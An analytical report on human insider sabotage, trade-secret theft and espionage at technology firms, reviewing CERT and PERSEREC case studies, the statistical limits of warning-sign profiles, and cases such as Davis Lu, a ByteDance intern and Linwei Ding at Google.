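# Insider sabotage, espionage and leaks at technology firms: who commits them, and what profiles and warning signs can predict

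## What counts as an insider act, and where the evidence comes from

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. This report covers human insiders, not AI systems. Most insiders never misuse their access, but a few use it to sabotage systems, steal trade secrets, spy or leak confidential material to the press. Technology firms face all of these threats, and much of what they own is files that one person can copy. Since the late 1980s, researchers, many of them working for the American and British governments, have collected such cases to learn who the insiders were and what they did beforehand. Employers who screen applicants or watch staff for warning signs rely on that research, and how far they can trust it depends on how the researchers found their cases.

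Current official definitions of an insider are broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted nearly the same wording in May 2023, according to its *Changes to Insider Risk Definitions*. Its predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), used a narrower definition in *Reducing Insider Risk*: a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In older research that uses the narrower definition, a statement such as "most insiders are men" therefore describes only wrongdoers, rather than the whole workforce.

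The harmful acts, and the one that the law may protect, are these:

| Act | Meaning | Invented example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Insider sabotage | An insider's deliberate damage to an organisation's systems, data, products or operations | An engineer who has missed a promotion deletes the saved copies of a half-trained model |
| Trade-secret theft | Taking confidential commercial or technical information for one's own use, a competitor or another party | A researcher takes the company's training code with her to the start-up she is founding |
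| Insider espionage | An insider's secret collection of information for a foreign state or a rival organisation | An administrator spends a year gathering chip plans for a foreign intelligence officer |
| Leak | Unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to the press, the public or another outside party | A product manager sends a reporter the test scores of an unreleased model |
| Whistleblowing | Disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger, which the law protects when it meets set conditions | A tester tells a regulator that her managers hid a failed safety test |

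One copied file can fall under several of these headings, depending on who receives it. An employee who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) has stolen a trade secret if they take them to a new employer, committed espionage if they hand them to a foreign intelligence officer, and leaked them if they post them on a public website. Researchers also define the categories differently. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) analyses the espionage database of PERSEREC, the US defence department's personnel security research centre. It counts leaks and economic espionage as types of espionage, alongside the classic kind in which a person passes national security information to a foreign government. Its percentages for "spies" therefore include some people whom others would call leakers. NPSA's training course *Insider risk mitigation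 digital learning* has its own five categories, two of which, violence and "process corruption" (mostly fraud), are outside the scope of this report.

This report also excludes careless acts and covers only deliberate ones. NPSA counts an insider event whether or not the insider meant it, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Definitions* likewise include insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who mails a customer list to the wrong address has caused an insider event in this sense. Wall (2013), an article that began as a white paper for the security company Symantec, gives well-meaning insiders a separate risk profile from malicious ones. This separation is sensible because someone who makes a mistake has no grievance to notice or plan to uncover.

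### Profiles, indicators and the terms for scoring them

A profile is a set of traits often found among known offenders, such as age, sex, job or personality. "A man of about thirty in a technical job" is a profile, and it fits a large part of the staff at a software company. A risk indicator is a fact or behaviour that a manager or security team could observe, and that is thought to raise the probability that a person will commit a harmful insider act. One example is an administrator creating an account that nobody approved.

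A predisposition is a lasting trait or history that someone brings to the job, such as a difficult personality or past rule-breaking. A stressor is an event that puts pressure on the person, such as a demotion, a debt or a divorce. Vetting is the checking of a person's identity, history and reliability before or during access to sensitive work. It focuses mostly on predispositions, because the stressors have often not happened yet.

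An indicator's sensitivity is the share of true offenders it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent people it leaves unflagged. Neither measure is enough alone, because a rule can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every employee or perfect specificity by flagging nobody. The base rate, which is the share of a whole workforce that commits the act in a given period, is low. NPSA's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* calls malicious insider activity relatively rare. A security manager with a list of flagged names mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true offenders, which depends on both the indicator and the base rate.

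The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how much more common an indicator is among offenders than among everyone else. Herbig reports that 91% of the 67 Americans in the database who began spying in 1990 or later were men. She also notes that men outnumber women four to one in the government and military jobs that give access to defence secrets. Men therefore make up about 80% of the people with the opportunity to spy, and the likelihood ratio for being male is roughly 1.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the trait does not help predict who offends. This estimate is rough, since some of the 67 held no such job, but it shows that a trait nearly all offenders share can be almost useless for prediction.

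### How researchers built the case collections

The best-known studies of sabotage come from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Their first report, in August 2004, covered 23 incidents in banking and finance. The second, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), covered 49 incidents of sabotage in US critical infrastructure sectors between 1996 and 2002. The researchers searched news and court databases and added computer-fraud cases that the Secret Service had investigated. They included only current or former employees and contractors who had intentionally exceeded or misused their access, and for the second report they left out people whose main aim was money or the theft of information.

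For each case, the team read investigative reports and court records and answered several hundred questions about the insider, the organisation and the technical side of the attack. They interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 law-enforcement or prosecuting agencies, but only one of the insiders. They worked backwards from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea. The study has no comparison group, because every case involved someone who had done harm.

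The collection has grown a great deal since. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw (2006), in *A Risk Mitigation Model*, reported 150 collected cases. They broke down 116 of them into 54 of sabotage, 44 of fraud and 40 of intellectual-property theft, with some cases counted under more than one type. U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* (2008) extended the series to information technology and telecommunications, the sector closest to technology firms. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from CERT's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, puts the collection at over 3,000 incidents. Researchers now have far more examples of offenders, but the collection still lacks innocent colleagues to compare them with.

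The defence department set up PERSEREC in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about twenty years. Its espionage database held 117 Americans when PERSEREC first reported on it in 1992, 150 in 2002, and 173 in 2008. By the time of Herbig's report it held 209, whose activities ran from 1947 to 2015. The information comes mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published case histories. Researchers looked for missing details in classified investigative files, and several coders entered the data over the years using a detailed codebook.

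The database includes people who defected or died before trial, received immunity, or plea-bargained to a lesser charge, provided there was clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage. This makes it less dependent on the courts than most collections, but it relies on the compilers' judgement of the evidence. Herbig compares three groups of spies by when they began: 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 afterwards. She occasionally compares a figure with the national census, but she has no matched group of people who held similar jobs and did not spy.

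PERSEREC has also built a narrower collection, described in *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019). It covers 83 people who pleaded guilty or were convicted in defence department cases from 1985 to 2017. The 392 variables for each person, coded from public information, include signs that were visible before the arrest.

In Britain, CPNI published the main findings of its insider data collection study in 2013. It defined an insider as someone who had misused their access or intended to, so the findings describe wrongdoers and include no comparison with their colleagues. The textbook *Mastering Risk Management* reports that unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information was the most frequent act, at 47%, and financial gain the main motive, also at 47%. In the American sabotage study, revenge was the most common motive. Much of that difference must come from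 how the cases were selected, since the American researchers excluded cases about money.

### What the collections miss

In *Insider Threats*, published in the same month as the sabotage study, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2005) made the most basic criticism of it, that the researchers had looked only at attacks somebody noticed. Most of the attackers were caught, but this did not impress him, because an attack that nobody traces to an insider never enters such a study. He added that network disruption is far more noticeable than theft. He was a little unfair on one point, since Keeney and colleagues do warn that their cases may not represent those missing from media, court and Secret Service records, and that this limits how far the findings generalise. But he was right on the substance, and the study's own results support him. Most victims discovered the attack only when a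 system behaved oddly or stopped working, which does not happen when an insider quietly copies files and leaves for a competitor.

An insider act may also never reach a case file. Companies may not call the police, and Keeney and colleagues list the usual reasons: too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence, and fear of bad publicity. In a 2004 survey they cite, only 70% of the responding security and law-enforcement executives could tell whether insiders or outsiders were behind an electronic crime or intrusion. Prosecutors had charged 90% of the insiders in the 49 sabotage cases, but this is about what one would expect from a search of court databases, so it tells us little about what usually happens to saboteurs.

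These filters can distort the findings that employers most want to use. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* suggests that cases involving disgruntled employees may be easier to discover because the person had already shown signs of discontent. A company reporting an incident to the police may also find disgruntlement the simplest and least embarrassing explanation. If either is true, case files overstate how many offenders were disgruntled. Thomas Sprinkmeier, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, raised a similar doubt about the 30% of saboteurs with an earlier arrest, asking whether a record makes people more likely to attack or more likely to be caught. Data on caught offenders alone cannot separate these explanations.

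Hindsight is a separate problem that better detection would not fix. The people who coded these cases, and the managers and investigators they interviewed, already knew how each case ended. An office quarrel that everyone would otherwise have forgotten can look like the first warning sign once the servers have gone down. In their slides, Cappelli and colleagues report that 100% of saboteurs had unmet expectations, based on the 25 cases with data. These expectations range from salary and promotion to privacy and relations with coworkers, and almost any employee would have some disappointment on that list. Their chart of personal predispositions has a category for saboteurs who exhibited one and another for those for whom the answer is unknown, but no category for saboteurs who had none.

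These cases only partly resemble an AI lab. The sabotage study covers a fairly similar sector, since 82% of the affected organisations were private and 63% were in information and telecommunications. But its incidents end in 2002, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The espionage evidence is more recent but comes from government. According to Herbig's summary, three-quarters of the spies who began in 1990 or later were civil servants and the rest were military. Jaros and colleagues drew all their cases from the defence department. People in such posts have often been vetted by the government for security clearances, so the traits that vetting screens out should be rarer among them than among a private company's staff.

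The missing comparison group is the biggest problem for prediction. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs had drawn attention before the attack for worrying or inappropriate behaviour, including lateness, truancy, arguments with coworkers and poor performance. That figure estimates sensitivity, and only for saboteurs who were discovered. The study does not record how many harmless employees at the same firms behaved the same way, so the specificity and likelihood ratio are unknown.

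Surveys of organisations do not give the share of employees who commit insider acts in a year, which is the base rate needed to make a prediction about one employee. Cappelli and colleagues report that 55% of participants in a 2006 survey had experienced an insider incident. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* cites a 2013 British survey in which 6% of 662 respondents had seen at least one case of sabotage of systems or data. Both figures count organisations with at least one incident, regardless of how many people they employ.

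## Who sabotages systems from inside

The typical saboteur in the American case files is an administrator or programmer who attacks an employer in anger after losing a job, a promotion or some control over the systems. That description comes mainly from the 49 incidents that Keeney and colleagues published in 2005. In one of them, a system administrator had built a defence manufacturer's network by himself and resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and bullied a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing coworkers, a logic bomb (hidden code that runs when a set condition is met) deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

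Few of the attacks did this much harm. Losses exceeded $10 million at 2% of the organisations, while 42% lost $20,000 or less.

Keeney and colleagues calculated each percentage from only the cases where they knew the answer. They flagged any question they could not answer for more than a tenth of the 49 cases, so each unflagged percentage is based on at least 45 cases.

| Finding | Share of saboteurs | Cases with data |
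|---|---|---|
| Male | 96% | At least 45 |
| Age | 17 to 60, average 32 | 43 |
| Married; never married; divorced | 49%; 45%; 4% | At least 45 |
| Technical job | 86% | At least 45 |
| Earlier arrest | 30% | At least 45 |
| Administrator access when hired | 57% | At least 45 |
| Other privileged access when hired | 33% | At least 45 |
| Authorised access at the time of the attack | 43% | At least 45 |
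| A specific event or series of events set off the attack | 92% | At least 45 |
| Grievance before the attack | 85% | At least 45 |
| Revenge among the motives | 84% | At least 45 |
| Earlier behaviour that worried someone | 80% | At least 45 |
| Formal disciplinary record | 31% | 42 |
| Planned the attack in advance | 62% | At least 45 |

Age and marital status do little to identify saboteurs. The figures for jobs and access are more striking, but this is partly because a person needs access to a database to delete it. They would also fit most of the harmless people in an IT department. A check of arrest records would have found nothing on 70% of the saboteurs. The recorded arrests were for offenses including violence (18% of the insiders), alcohol or drugs (11%) and theft (11%).

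The circumstances of the attacks are more informative. The most common trigger was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). By the time of the attack, 59% of the insiders had left their jobs. Employers had fired 48% of these 29 people and laid off 7%, but 38% had resigned, so a company that worried only about people it fired would have missed them.

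In 26% of all cases, the employer never disabled the insider's access after they left, and in another 31% it disabled the access but the insider got in anyway. In the 26 cases where the researchers knew how the organisation handled shared passwords, 65% of the organisations did not change them when someone left. An employer can fix failures like these without predicting anyone's behaviour.

Almost all of the worrying behaviour (97%) came to the attention of people at work, and in 74% of those cases it had consequences for the insider. Roughly 59% of all the saboteurs had faced such consequences, about twice the share with a formal disciplinary record, so personnel files would have missed many of them. In 31% of the cases somebody else, most often a coworker, knew about the insider's plans or activities. A fifth of the insiders had made a direct threat, but only one had addressed it to the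 target. Grievances would have been harder for managers to spot, since 85% of the insiders held one but other people saw only 57% of the insiders as disgruntled.

Keeney and colleagues also report that 85% of the insiders did not consider how severe the consequences might be. The team interviewed only one insider, so this figure depends mostly on what other people inferred. If it is correct, threats of prosecution would have deterred few of these insiders.

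### What changes in the technology sector

The Secret Service and CERT's 2008 study of information technology and telecommunications covers 52 incidents and 57 insiders at internet providers, software and hardware makers, online businesses and similar firms. It drew on the same pool of about 150 cases from 1996 to 2002 as the 2005 study, so it is not an independent check on the earlier findings. About 31 of the 49 sabotage cases in the 2005 study came from this sector, and 30 of the 52 incidents in the 2008 study involved sabotage, so these are probably almost the same cases. The 2008 study adds 22 incidents of theft or fraud without sabotage.

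The pattern is weaker in a sample that also includes thieves and fraudsters. In that sample, 63% of the insiders held technical jobs, compared with 86% of the saboteurs. Revenge was a motive for 56%, compared with 84% of the saboteurs, and 55% had shown worrying behaviour, compared with 80%. Other people saw 32% of the insiders as disgruntled. Planning was more common than among the saboteurs, at 76%, and half of the insiders still had authorised access when they acted. Based on 47 people, 38% had an earlier arrest.

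The drop in worrying behaviour allows a rough estimate of how many insiders who committed no sabotage had worried someone beforehand. About 31 of all 57 insiders had done so. If the 30 or so saboteurs did so at the 2005 rate of 80%, they account for 24 of the 31, which leaves seven of the 27 non-saboteurs, or about a quarter. The estimate assumes that saboteurs in this sector resemble those in the wider study, but it suggests that the familiar picture of the visibly angry employee fits saboteurs, and that looking for such employees would miss most thieves.

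It may also miss the insiders who cause the largest losses. Of the insiders who caused more than $400,000 in damage, 75% held non-technical jobs, while 80% of those who caused smaller losses held technical ones. Fraud probably explains much of this difference, since a claims processor can steal a lot of money without technical skill.

Not all saboteurs want revenge, so a manager who looks only for bitter employees can miss some of them. One employee of a large telecommunications company wanted to "save the day" and impress his new supervisor. He used a contractor's badge to enter the network operations centre and took down the system that gave callers' addresses to the emergency services. He also stole 55 backup tapes. Some areas had no backup for the emergency service, and the damage came to more than $200,000.

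### CERT's model of how an attack builds up

Percentages describe the saboteurs but don't show the order of events. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) tried to reconstruct that order from 30 of the 49 cases. They used system dynamics, which models a problem as a set of quantities that influence one another and looks for feedback loops among them. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. To teach the model, they invented a company, iAssemble, and its only system administrator, Ian.

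The sequence starts with expectations. Ian has run the company's systems for four years with total control, and under lax management each freedom he enjoys leads him to expect more. This reinforcing loop can run for years without trouble. Then something takes away the freedom or recognition he has become used to. In the real cases, this might be a low bonus or a new supervisor who enforced the rules. At iAssemble, the managers give the new post of lead administrator to someone else, and Ian becomes disgruntled because his expectation wasn't met.

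Disgruntlement first shows up at work as arguing with coworkers, arriving late or doing the job badly. A manager who notices may respond with a sanction such as a reprimand, a demotion or reduced access. The sanction may stop the behaviour, as managers expect, or the new disappointment may make the employee angrier, which leads to worse behaviour and further sanctions. In the model, the outcome depends largely on the employee's predispositions.

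An employee who stays angry may start preparing an attack. Access paths, the routes by which someone can reach a critical system, are central to the model. An insider can create a path that the employer does not know about, such as an unauthorised account. Employers also lose track of existing paths, as when a manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period, keeps no record of doing so, and later leaves the company. Hidden paths make preparations easier to conceal, and successful concealment can embolden a cautious insider to go further.

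Moore and colleagues add a feedback loop on the employer's side, which they call the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff may let monitoring lapse, so they discover fewer warning signs, which seems to confirm their trust.

Insiders often attack around the time they leave the company. In the iAssemble case, Ian's conduct worsens for several months until the company fires him without first cutting off all his access. That day, he plants a logic bomb using the account of a coworker with whom he had shared passwords. A week later, it deletes the programs that the business depends on.

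Moore and colleagues summarise the cases in seven observations:

| Observation | Share of the modelled cases |
|---|---|
| Most saboteurs had personal predispositions that raised the risk | 100% |
| Most were disgruntled because of unmet expectations | 100% had unmet expectations |
| Stressful events, including sanctions, usually contributed | 97% |
| Worrying behaviour was often visible, but the organisation ignored it | 97% had drawn attention |
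| Organisations often failed to detect technical preparations | 87% |
| Saboteurs created or used access paths unknown to management, and most attacked after termination | 75% created such paths |
| Weak physical and electronic access controls made the sabotage easier | 93% |

Some of the paper's percentages are based on fewer than the full 30 cases. For example, no whole number of cases out of 30 makes 75%, so the team must have lacked the answer for some of them. The paper also reports that 92% of the saboteurs in the larger, older study attacked after a negative event at work, but that study's figure covered any specific event or series of events.

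The choice of cases probably makes the pattern look neater than it was. In *An Experience Using System Dynamics to Facilitate an Insider Threat Workshop*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues left out 19 of the 49 cases because the files lacked the information they needed. An employee who quarrels with colleagues for months will tend to leave a thicker file. Worrying behaviour appears in 97% of the 30 modelled cases but in 80% of the full 49, which implies that only about half of the 19 omitted saboteurs had shown it. If the researchers applied the same standard both times, their model describes the saboteurs who were easiest to spot in advance. They also validated the model against the cases they had used to build it, so its good fit is weak evidence that it would fit new ones.

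Like the 2005 study, the model has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the same sequence ends harmlessly, as when someone resents missing a promotion and then finds another job. The cases also cannot show whether sanctions made people angrier or whether the angriest people were sanctioned most.

Moore and colleagues write that predispositions explain why some insiders attack while coworkers in the same conditions do not. This claim is the hardest to accept, because they did not study the coworkers. The paper's list of observable signs is also very wide, ranging from arrests and bullying to panic attacks, seizure disorders and poor personal hygiene.

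Moore and colleagues warn that their findings can't be generalised to other cases with any confidence, and that they rarely had data on whether their proposed countermeasures work. They add that because such attacks are rare, it will always be difficult to study them by following employees over time to see who commits one. The model is more useful for showing where an employer could step in than for identifying the next saboteur.

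### How later technology cases compare

CERT's later cases differ from the picture of a former employee breaking back in. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) examined 49 insiders, from more than 700 cases, who had attacked through programming, such as by changing source code or planting a logic bomb. The 2005 study also covered 49 insiders, but the samples are different. In the 2013 sample, 34 were current employees or contractors, 13 were former ones, and the status of two was unknown. Insiders who used a system account most often used their own. These findings suggest that cutting off access at departure would come too late for many technically skilled insiders. However, the sample mixes sabotage with fraud, which is easier to commit while still employed, so it does not prove that sabotage itself changed.

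In one case, a software developer at a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment moved to another state and had to become a contractor, with worse benefits. As the relationship soured, the company gave the developer a month's notice but left the remote access in place. The developer logged in during working hours, deleted several pieces of software in development, and resigned the same day. This fits the 2005 pattern of grievance and lost employment well, although the developer was still working for the company at the time of the attack. In another case, the authorities arrested three employees of an insurance-data provider in connection with sabotage that lasted eight months, and courts convicted two of them. The CERT model follows one person's disappointment, so it explains little about how a group forms.

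Davis Lu's case is more recent. He worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Developer Who Hacked Former Employer's Systems Sentenced to Prison*. Local reporters identified the company as Eaton, a power-management firm, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). In 2018 a corporate reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he began to sabotage the network. By August 2019, Fox News reports, he had planted code that crashed systems and stopped colleagues from logging in. He had also built a "kill switch" to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. In September the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop back, according to PC Gamer. The kill switch went off when the company disabled his account.

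Prosecutors charged Lu in April 2021. A court convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and later sentenced him to four years in prison. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Much of Lu's case matches the older ones. He was a man in a technical job who lost status and access, prepared his attack in advance, and did part of the damage as he was leaving. But he was about 49 at the time, well above the average age of 32, and had worked there for nearly 12 years. He also began the sabotage many months before he left. A company-wide reorganisation triggered it, so the case can be explained without the middle part of CERT's model, in which a manager punishes bad behaviour and makes it worse.

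Lu's kill switch set off the lockout when his account was disabled, which complicates the 2005 study's practical lesson that employers should disable a leaver's access immediately. CERT had allowed for this in principle, because the iAssemble exercise treats a logic bomb as an access path that remains after the employer has closed all the others. An employer facing someone like Lu would have to find the code before removing him, for instance by having a second person review all changes to live systems.

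The case closest to an AI lab comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024 it dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model-training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, October 2024). The intern belonged to the commercialisation technology team, which worked on advertising. According to rumours on Chinese social media, the interference disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the interference had affected only a research project and none of its commercial products or large models.

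ByteDance later issued an internal disciplinary notice that attributed the intern's actions to dissatisfaction with the team, according to the South China Morning Post. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* describes the intern as a doctoral student who was apparently unhappy about how the company allocated resources. Almost everything public about the case comes from ByteDance, which had reasons to play down the damage and to blame one person. The intern's guilt and motive are therefore the employer's allegations, not established facts as in Lu's case.

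If ByteDance's account is right, the intern resembled earlier saboteurs in having a grievance and a technical job, but in little else. The intern had not lost a job or a promotion before acting, and was still working at the company. Only two of the 49 saboteurs in the 2005 study were temporary employees, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when hired. An employer that scrutinized only senior administrators would have overlooked this intern, even though junior researchers at an AI company may need access to training jobs.

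The target also differed from those in the 2005 study, where most victims noticed a problem because a system malfunctioned. Training runs often fail or give poor results because of things such as software bugs and faulty hardware, so a research team may spend a long time looking for a mistake before anyone suspects a colleague.

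## Who steals trade secrets and who spies

Trade-secret thieves mostly act while still employed, using access they were given for their work. By contrast, 59% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had already left their jobs when they attacked. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, a 2011 study for CERT, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues examined 48 American thefts of confidential or proprietary information. Three-quarters of the insiders were current employees, and nearly as many had authorised access to the material they took. Of the thefts that the researchers could time, 78% happened during working hours.

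The thieves were also less likely to hold technical positions (56%, compared with 86% of the saboteurs), and none of them used a system administrator's privileges to commit the theft. Signs of job dissatisfaction appeared in 23% of the theft cases, whereas other people had seen 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled. That gap is wide, though the two studies may have measured dissatisfaction differently.

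At the time of the theft, 65% of them had accepted a job with another company or had started a competing one. In CERT's 2006 collection of 40 thefts, Cappelli and colleagues found that almost half of the thieves had a new position. They listed money, disgruntlement and entitlement as the motives, and noted that some of the thieves did not realise they were doing anything wrong.

### CERT's two patterns of theft

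CERT's researchers found one sequence of events that fitted almost every sabotage case, but they needed two overlapping models for theft, according to their book chapter on InformIT. The "entitled independent" (27 of the 48 theft cases) acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. The "ambitious leader" (21 cases) recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as launching a rival product. Moore and colleagues developed the two models through long group discussions of the cases, all of which had led to an American prosecution, and they accept that other researchers might see different patterns.

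The entitled independent starts out as a good employee. As he puts more time into a product and contributes more to it, he comes to feel that it is partly his. Praise can strengthen this feeling. One of the researchers met an employee who seemed a serious risk and whose employer had told him his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars". When the company then refuses the entitled independent a raise, a promotion or a relocation, or threatens layoffs, he feels less loyal and looks for another job. Once he has an offer, he wants to take his work with him.

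Some cases fit this story closely. After failing to get a raise, one insider stole the client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business. Another lost his job and then broke into the office to see whether his former colleagues had made progress on the product he had helped develop. But 37% of the entitled independents took the information only in case they ever needed it.

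| Finding | Entitled independents (27) | Ambitious leaders (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% |
| Disregarded a signed intellectual-property agreement | 41% | 48% |
| Stole within their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Had helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
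| Stole within a month of leaving | 52% | 62% |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |

The evidence that "entitled independents" feel they own what they steal is weaker than the name suggests. Moore and colleagues concede that they cannot easily measure this feeling without interviewing the thieves. They rely on interviews in some cases and on the finding that 60% of this group had either helped develop the stolen material or signed an agreement about who owned it. Ignoring such an agreement doesn't establish a sense of ownership, since the thief may simply expect to get away with it. Only ten of the 27 entitled independents had helped develop what they took, compared with 13 of the 21 ambitious leaders. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that entitled independents are more likely to steal their own work. A feeling of ownership may well lie behind many thefts, but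 these data don't show that it distinguishes entitled independents from ambitious leaders.

Ambitious leaders are less often unhappy at work and expect a larger reward. Of these insiders, 52% planned to develop a competing product or lure clients away, 38% were working with a competitor that was going to hire them, and 10% sold the information. In one case, the head of a securities firm's public finance department had his staff collect documents for a competitor. He sent in everyone's resignation over a weekend, and they all started at the competitor the following week.

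These thefts take more preparation because the leader often lacks full access. In 52% of the cases, the main insider had authorised access to only part of the target. One woman had been sending documents to a foreign company for almost two years when, only weeks before leaving the country, she asked her supervisor to put her on a special project with more sensitive material. Dividing up access forces such a person to ask for more access or involve colleagues, which an employer can notice, but the division alone doesn't stop them. In the model, recruits also find it harder to back out as they put more time into the plan and others depend on them more. Moore and colleagues take this step from psychological research on sunk costs and say they cannot be sure it happened in their cases.

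The "leader" group is broader than its name suggests, since at least 12 of its 21 cases had no inside accomplice. Insiders colluded with another insider in only about nine of all 48 cases, or roughly 19%. Twelve of the 21 leader cases involved a theft meant to benefit a foreign government or company. Moore and colleagues treat the wish to help a foreign country as a kind of implicit recruitment, so they count a lone thief with a foreign beneficiary as part of this group. They write that these thieves' loyalty to their native country outweighed their loyalty to their employer. But the beneficiary of a theft is easier to establish than the thief's loyalties, and a person may choose a foreign company for the salary.

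The timing of the thefts is the most useful finding for an employer. Across both groups, 56% of the insiders stole something within a month of leaving, so a company that reviews a person's recent downloads when they resign has a chance of catching a little over half of such thefts before the person goes. A review of only the last month would miss the rest, and would show only the end of thefts that began earlier. In 29% of the cases, including nine of the 21 leader cases, the theft began more than a month before the insider left.

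In the study, 44% of the insiders stole despite having signed an agreement. The study covers only people who stole, so it cannot show whether such agreements deter others.

Surprisingly few of the thefts came to light through computer monitoring. When the researchers could identify who discovered a theft, it was a non-technical employee 72% of the time. Thefts were also discovered through customers, coworkers and the sudden appearance of a competitor. One man was demonstrating a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show when his old coworkers saw it and alerted the authorities. Thieves who never use what they copied are harder to discover in these ways, so the true share of entitled independents who took information just in case is probably higher than 37%.

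### The Linwei Ding case at Google

The best-documented recent case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for chip-design companies, and joined Google in 2019. He helped develop the software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the job also gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware.

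Ding was looking for other work long before he copied any of the files he was charged over. The Wire China, reporting from the trial, says his contact with a recruiter in China began in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little result, and then to Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to its chairman in May 2022. He began moving files to a personal account on 21 May, and Rongshu formally offered him the job on 13 June, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

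Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into notes on his work laptop and uploaded the notes to a personal cloud account. He did this from May 2022 until the spring of 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment. By the trial, the government's total had reached 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

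Meanwhile, he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, meeting investors on Rongshu's behalf. After leaving Rongshu in April, he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and joined a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he gave the incubator a fake reference from a Google vice-president who had never met him, using an email account he had set up in the man's name. In November 2023 he presented Zhisuan on stage in Beijing, promising in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

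Google missed one chance to stop Ding before anyone else raised the alarm. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, and the staff worried that he might soon leave and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator called him by video and thought he did not seem to be in the office. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. He denied having or seeking another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. According to the indictment, another employee used Ding's badge that month to make it look as though he was at work in California.

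On 29 December someone tipped off Google about Ding's Beijing presentation. Its investigators then found hundreds of uploads in the activity logs from his work laptop, many with file names that matched the internal code names of Google's most advanced chips. Google therefore already had this evidence when its investigator spoke to Ding three weeks before the tip. The investigator had correctly suspected that Ding might be leaving, but accepted his word that he wasn't.

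Google went to the FBI within days, and agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024. A grand jury indicted him that March on four counts of trade-secret theft. A second indictment, in February 2025, raised the total to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The defence argued that Ding had taken notes to remember his own work, and that he had never used, passed on or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. After an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury deliberated for only three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

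Judge Vince Chhabria set aside Ding's espionage convictions because of the timing of the evidence. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the government cited Ding's application in late 2023 to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing power. It also cited his plans to work with two state-controlled entities. But Ding had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, and most of the evidence about the Chinese state dated from autumn 2023.

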